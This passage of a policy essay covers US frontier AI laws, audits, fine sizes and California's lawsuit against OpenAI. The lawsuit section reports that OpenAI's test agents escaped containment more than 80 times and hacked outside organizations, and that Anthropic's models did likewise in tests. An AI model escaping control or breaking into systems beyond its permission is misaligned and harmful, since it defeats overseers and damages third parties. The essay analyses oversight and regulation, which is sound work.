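Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

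The audits should catch companies that don't do what they promise, a check missing from OpenAI's recent agreements with outside evaluators. They are less useful when the promises themselves are weak. If a framework calls for two days of testing, an auditor can confirm that the company tested for two days without assessing whether that was enough. The developer also chooses and hires the auditor, so auditors have the same incentives that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat.

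Illinois will require audits of large developers starting in 2028, but few auditors exist yet to do them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting only in 2030 to give the new profession time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no audit requirement. In Illinois, a company that first qualifies as a large developer after audits begin will have 90 days before the duty applies, according to Wilson Sonsini.

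Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed requiring them to enroll with a state agency and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defense could persuade a company to accept outside inspection, but the public would be worse off if the certifier was lenient, because victims would lose some of their power to sue in return for a weak inspection.

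DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verifiers would work there. Licensing would let a regulator expel dishonest auditors, but the regulator would still have to check some of the audits to identify them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has some similar aims. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it. OpenAI says its narrow agreements with four evaluators fulfill the Accord, but nobody has the authority to decide whether they do.

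The Accord has one advantage over state law in that it covered six major companies nationwide on the day they signed. It may also have an indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely tells customers it follows the Accord could face an ordinary claim for deceptive business practices.

### A million dollars in seven and a half minutes

A company with revenue of $70 billion a year earns about $133,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would take to earn the amount of each maximum penalty.

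| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of any of the three state laws | $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Later violation in New York before the amendment | $30 million | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act | $2.1 billion | 11 days |

The $70 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed people who described OpenAI's recurring revenue to Axios in September, and OpenAI doesn't publish comparable accounts. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is more reliable and gives almost the same result. At that rate, Anthropic would have taken in $1 million in about eight minutes.

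The European figure needs more correction, because the AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year. If a company's revenue grew from $20 billion to $70 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be $600 million, less than 1% of its current revenue. In the earlier example, where a developer gained $200 million by skipping a safeguard, a $600 million fine would deter the developer if the chance of paying it was above one in three.

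American legislators originally proposed larger fines. According to California's committee, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York made the same cut for first violations and reduced the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. The cuts probably matter less than their size suggests, because even $30 million is well below the gain in the example.

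Fines can add up when a company commits many violations. A developer that published ten false statements might owe California $10 million, depending on how a court counted the violations. A finding that a company lied could also drive away customers and make its other claims harder to believe. All of these consequences depend on somebody discovering the violation and bringing a case.

### A New York City law that few employers seemed to follow

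New York City's regulation of hiring software shows how little a disclosure law may achieve when nobody looks hard for violations. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

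For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so at most 5% of these employers had visibly published an audit.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might believe its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

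The city relied mainly on complaints to find violators, but a rejected candidate rarely knows that software played a part. A New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The agency had found one case of noncompliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

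If all 17 were real violations, the agency had caught about 6% of them at companies it had chosen to examine. The chance of exposure across the whole city must have been lower. With fines this small, an employer that worried its tool was biased had little financial reason to commission an audit that might prove it.

Frontier AI should be easier to police because there are only a few developers, and an official can read all their reports. Revenue above $500 million is also a clearer test than whether software "substantially" assists a decision. But outsiders can't easily verify how much computing power a company used to train a model. The definition of an incident has the same weakness as the New York law, since a developer that reports nothing may have had no incident or may have decided that what happened didn't qualify. An agency that waits for complaints will learn little about models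 that only the developer's staff use.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. On September 29 his office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

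The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure.

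Bonta relied on two laws that are not specific to AI. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which allows the state to challenge OpenAI's safety claims as misleading. Under the second, public nuisance law, the state claims that OpenAI created a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California courts have accepted this argument against companies that promoted lead paint, but applying it to the testing of AI agents is new.

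The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fines. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order to give up profits would remove the gain from skipping a safeguard, so the state wouldn't have to estimate how large a fine would exceed that gain.

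California is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue at $70 billion a year. If each misleading message to a customer counted, the penalty could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

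OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations during tests, but a problem shared by the whole industry could still result from careless testing.

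The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, a subpoena may not be enough to get information from a company willing to contest it. Yet the state learned about the 80 incidents from OpenAI. They weren't all cyberattacks, but the number gives the public a much better idea of how often containment fails than an account of one break-in would.

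No court has ruled on these allegations. A Reuters report from about a week after the filing, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, added only Bonta's restatement of his case. It is too early to say whether the lawsuit will change OpenAI's behavior, especially as the company strengthened its safeguards before Bonta sued.

California had a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence that a government can act against an industry it depends on, at least after an incident as public as this one.

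A group of states has also demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The FTC is investigating the industry under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it can seek an order against the practice, then large fines if the company breaks the order.

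The European Commission has more direct powers over AI models. Its AI Office can request documents, test models itself and, if necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, so a developer that responded as California says OpenAI did could be fined for the response alone.

### Costs for smaller firms

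Compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but about 0.0014% for one with $70 billion. The smaller company also has fewer staff to spare for interviews and paperwork.

Even so, a cost of 0.2% of revenue is unlikely to determine whether a company survives. Most startups pay nothing under SB 53 because they never train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A startup that does must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but the framework requirement and civil penalties apply only to large developers.

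The exemption creates a different problem, because revenue reflects a company's ability to pay but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded company could train a very capable model before selling anything. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and told a state agency to review the definitions every year.

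### Conflicting state rules and federal pre-emption

Developers complain that they can't follow fifty different AI laws. Opponents of state regulation want Congress to override state laws with federal law, which is called pre-emption. When New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025, Government Technology reported that the administration was threatening, under a new executive order, to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI rules it opposed.

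The complaint that state laws conflict is weak for the three frontier AI laws. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can serve all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws are similar enough to have created a national standard in practice. The complaint would be stronger if twenty states each required a separate audit with different questions. States could avoid this by accepting each other's audits, much as SB 53 allows California to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

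A single federal law would be simpler than separate state laws, and it would strengthen oversight if it included audits and larger fines. But a ban on state laws with no federal replacement would leave companies free to stop publishing the disclosures those laws require. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general raised a similar objection in November 2025, when they asked Congress to reject a pre-emption clause in a defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

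Courts could also limit what states may require. xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers publish information about their training data, and later sued to stop Colorado from enforcing an AI law. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* analyzes the constitutional dispute in the California case, which the Open Markets Institute (2026) calls one of the first federal appeals to test whether states can demand transparency from AI developers. A ruling for xAI might encourage developers to challenge SB 53 as well, though SB 53 would be easier to defend on at least one point because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

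### Duties tied to a release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a safety report by the day a developer releases a model, which may encourage rushed testing. Suppose good testing takes six weeks, but a developer finishes training four weeks before a launch it has already announced. It can test for four weeks, publish a truthful report and release the model on schedule. The laws require the developer to summarize its tests and results but don't specifically require it to say how long it tested, so readers might never notice that it stopped early.

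The law allows a company to delay a launch, but companies often set the date first, under commercial pressure, and a reporting duty then adds writing to the work they must finish by that date. Legislators could require developers to state when they finished the model, when testing began and which planned tests they dropped. This would add almost no burden and would make a rushed release visible.

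A duty tied to release also does not cover models that companies use only internally. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to outsiders, so Anthropic had no duty to publish a release report on Model 2. Anthropic must still send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 lets the company propose another reasonable schedule, while the RAISE Act requires New York's new oversight office to approve any alternative schedule.

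Regular reports reduce the pressure of a launch date and cover unreleased models, but a dangerous model can appear the day after a report. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold for the strictest duties. Officials can therefore learn about a model during training, when there is still time to ask for better tests.

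### Progress or capture

Anthropic proposed a national transparency law in July 2025. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and made it illegal for them to lie about compliance. California enacted similar rules that September with Anthropic's support. Critics see Anthropic's role as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. Anthropic already published most of what the law required, so it had to change little, while rivals that disclosed less had to publish more.

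A rule that benefits Anthropic can also benefit the public. The companies that rank lowest on transparency most need a legal minimum, and a promise that a state can enforce is better than a voluntary one. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its most expensive duties, so it is a poor way for a large company to keep out startups.

The amendments made to SB 53 before it passed give the charge of capture more support. Legislators cut the maximum fine, dropped the audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and made assessments of internal models confidential, all of which benefited developers. But legislators had another reason to compromise, because California's governor had vetoed a stronger AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The amendments alone can't show whether legislators were giving in to the industry or trying to avoid another veto.

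In New York, disclosure rules displaced a stronger limit. The legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version replaced that ban with disclosure rules closely based on SB 53. In California, the stronger bill had failed before SB 53 existed, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all.

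Illinois's law is evidence for the more hopeful view that disclosure prepares the way for stronger rules. Less than a year after California enacted SB 53, Illinois adopted the same basic design and added audits. An auditor needs a written framework to check a company against, and a state needs published claims before it can prove that any were false. New York's office must also recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, which will give legislators regular occasions to revisit it.

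Legislators could write stronger duties into a disclosure law from the start and have them take effect on a fixed later date, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. Companies would then have time to prepare, but to avoid the stronger rules they would need to persuade the legislature to change the law.
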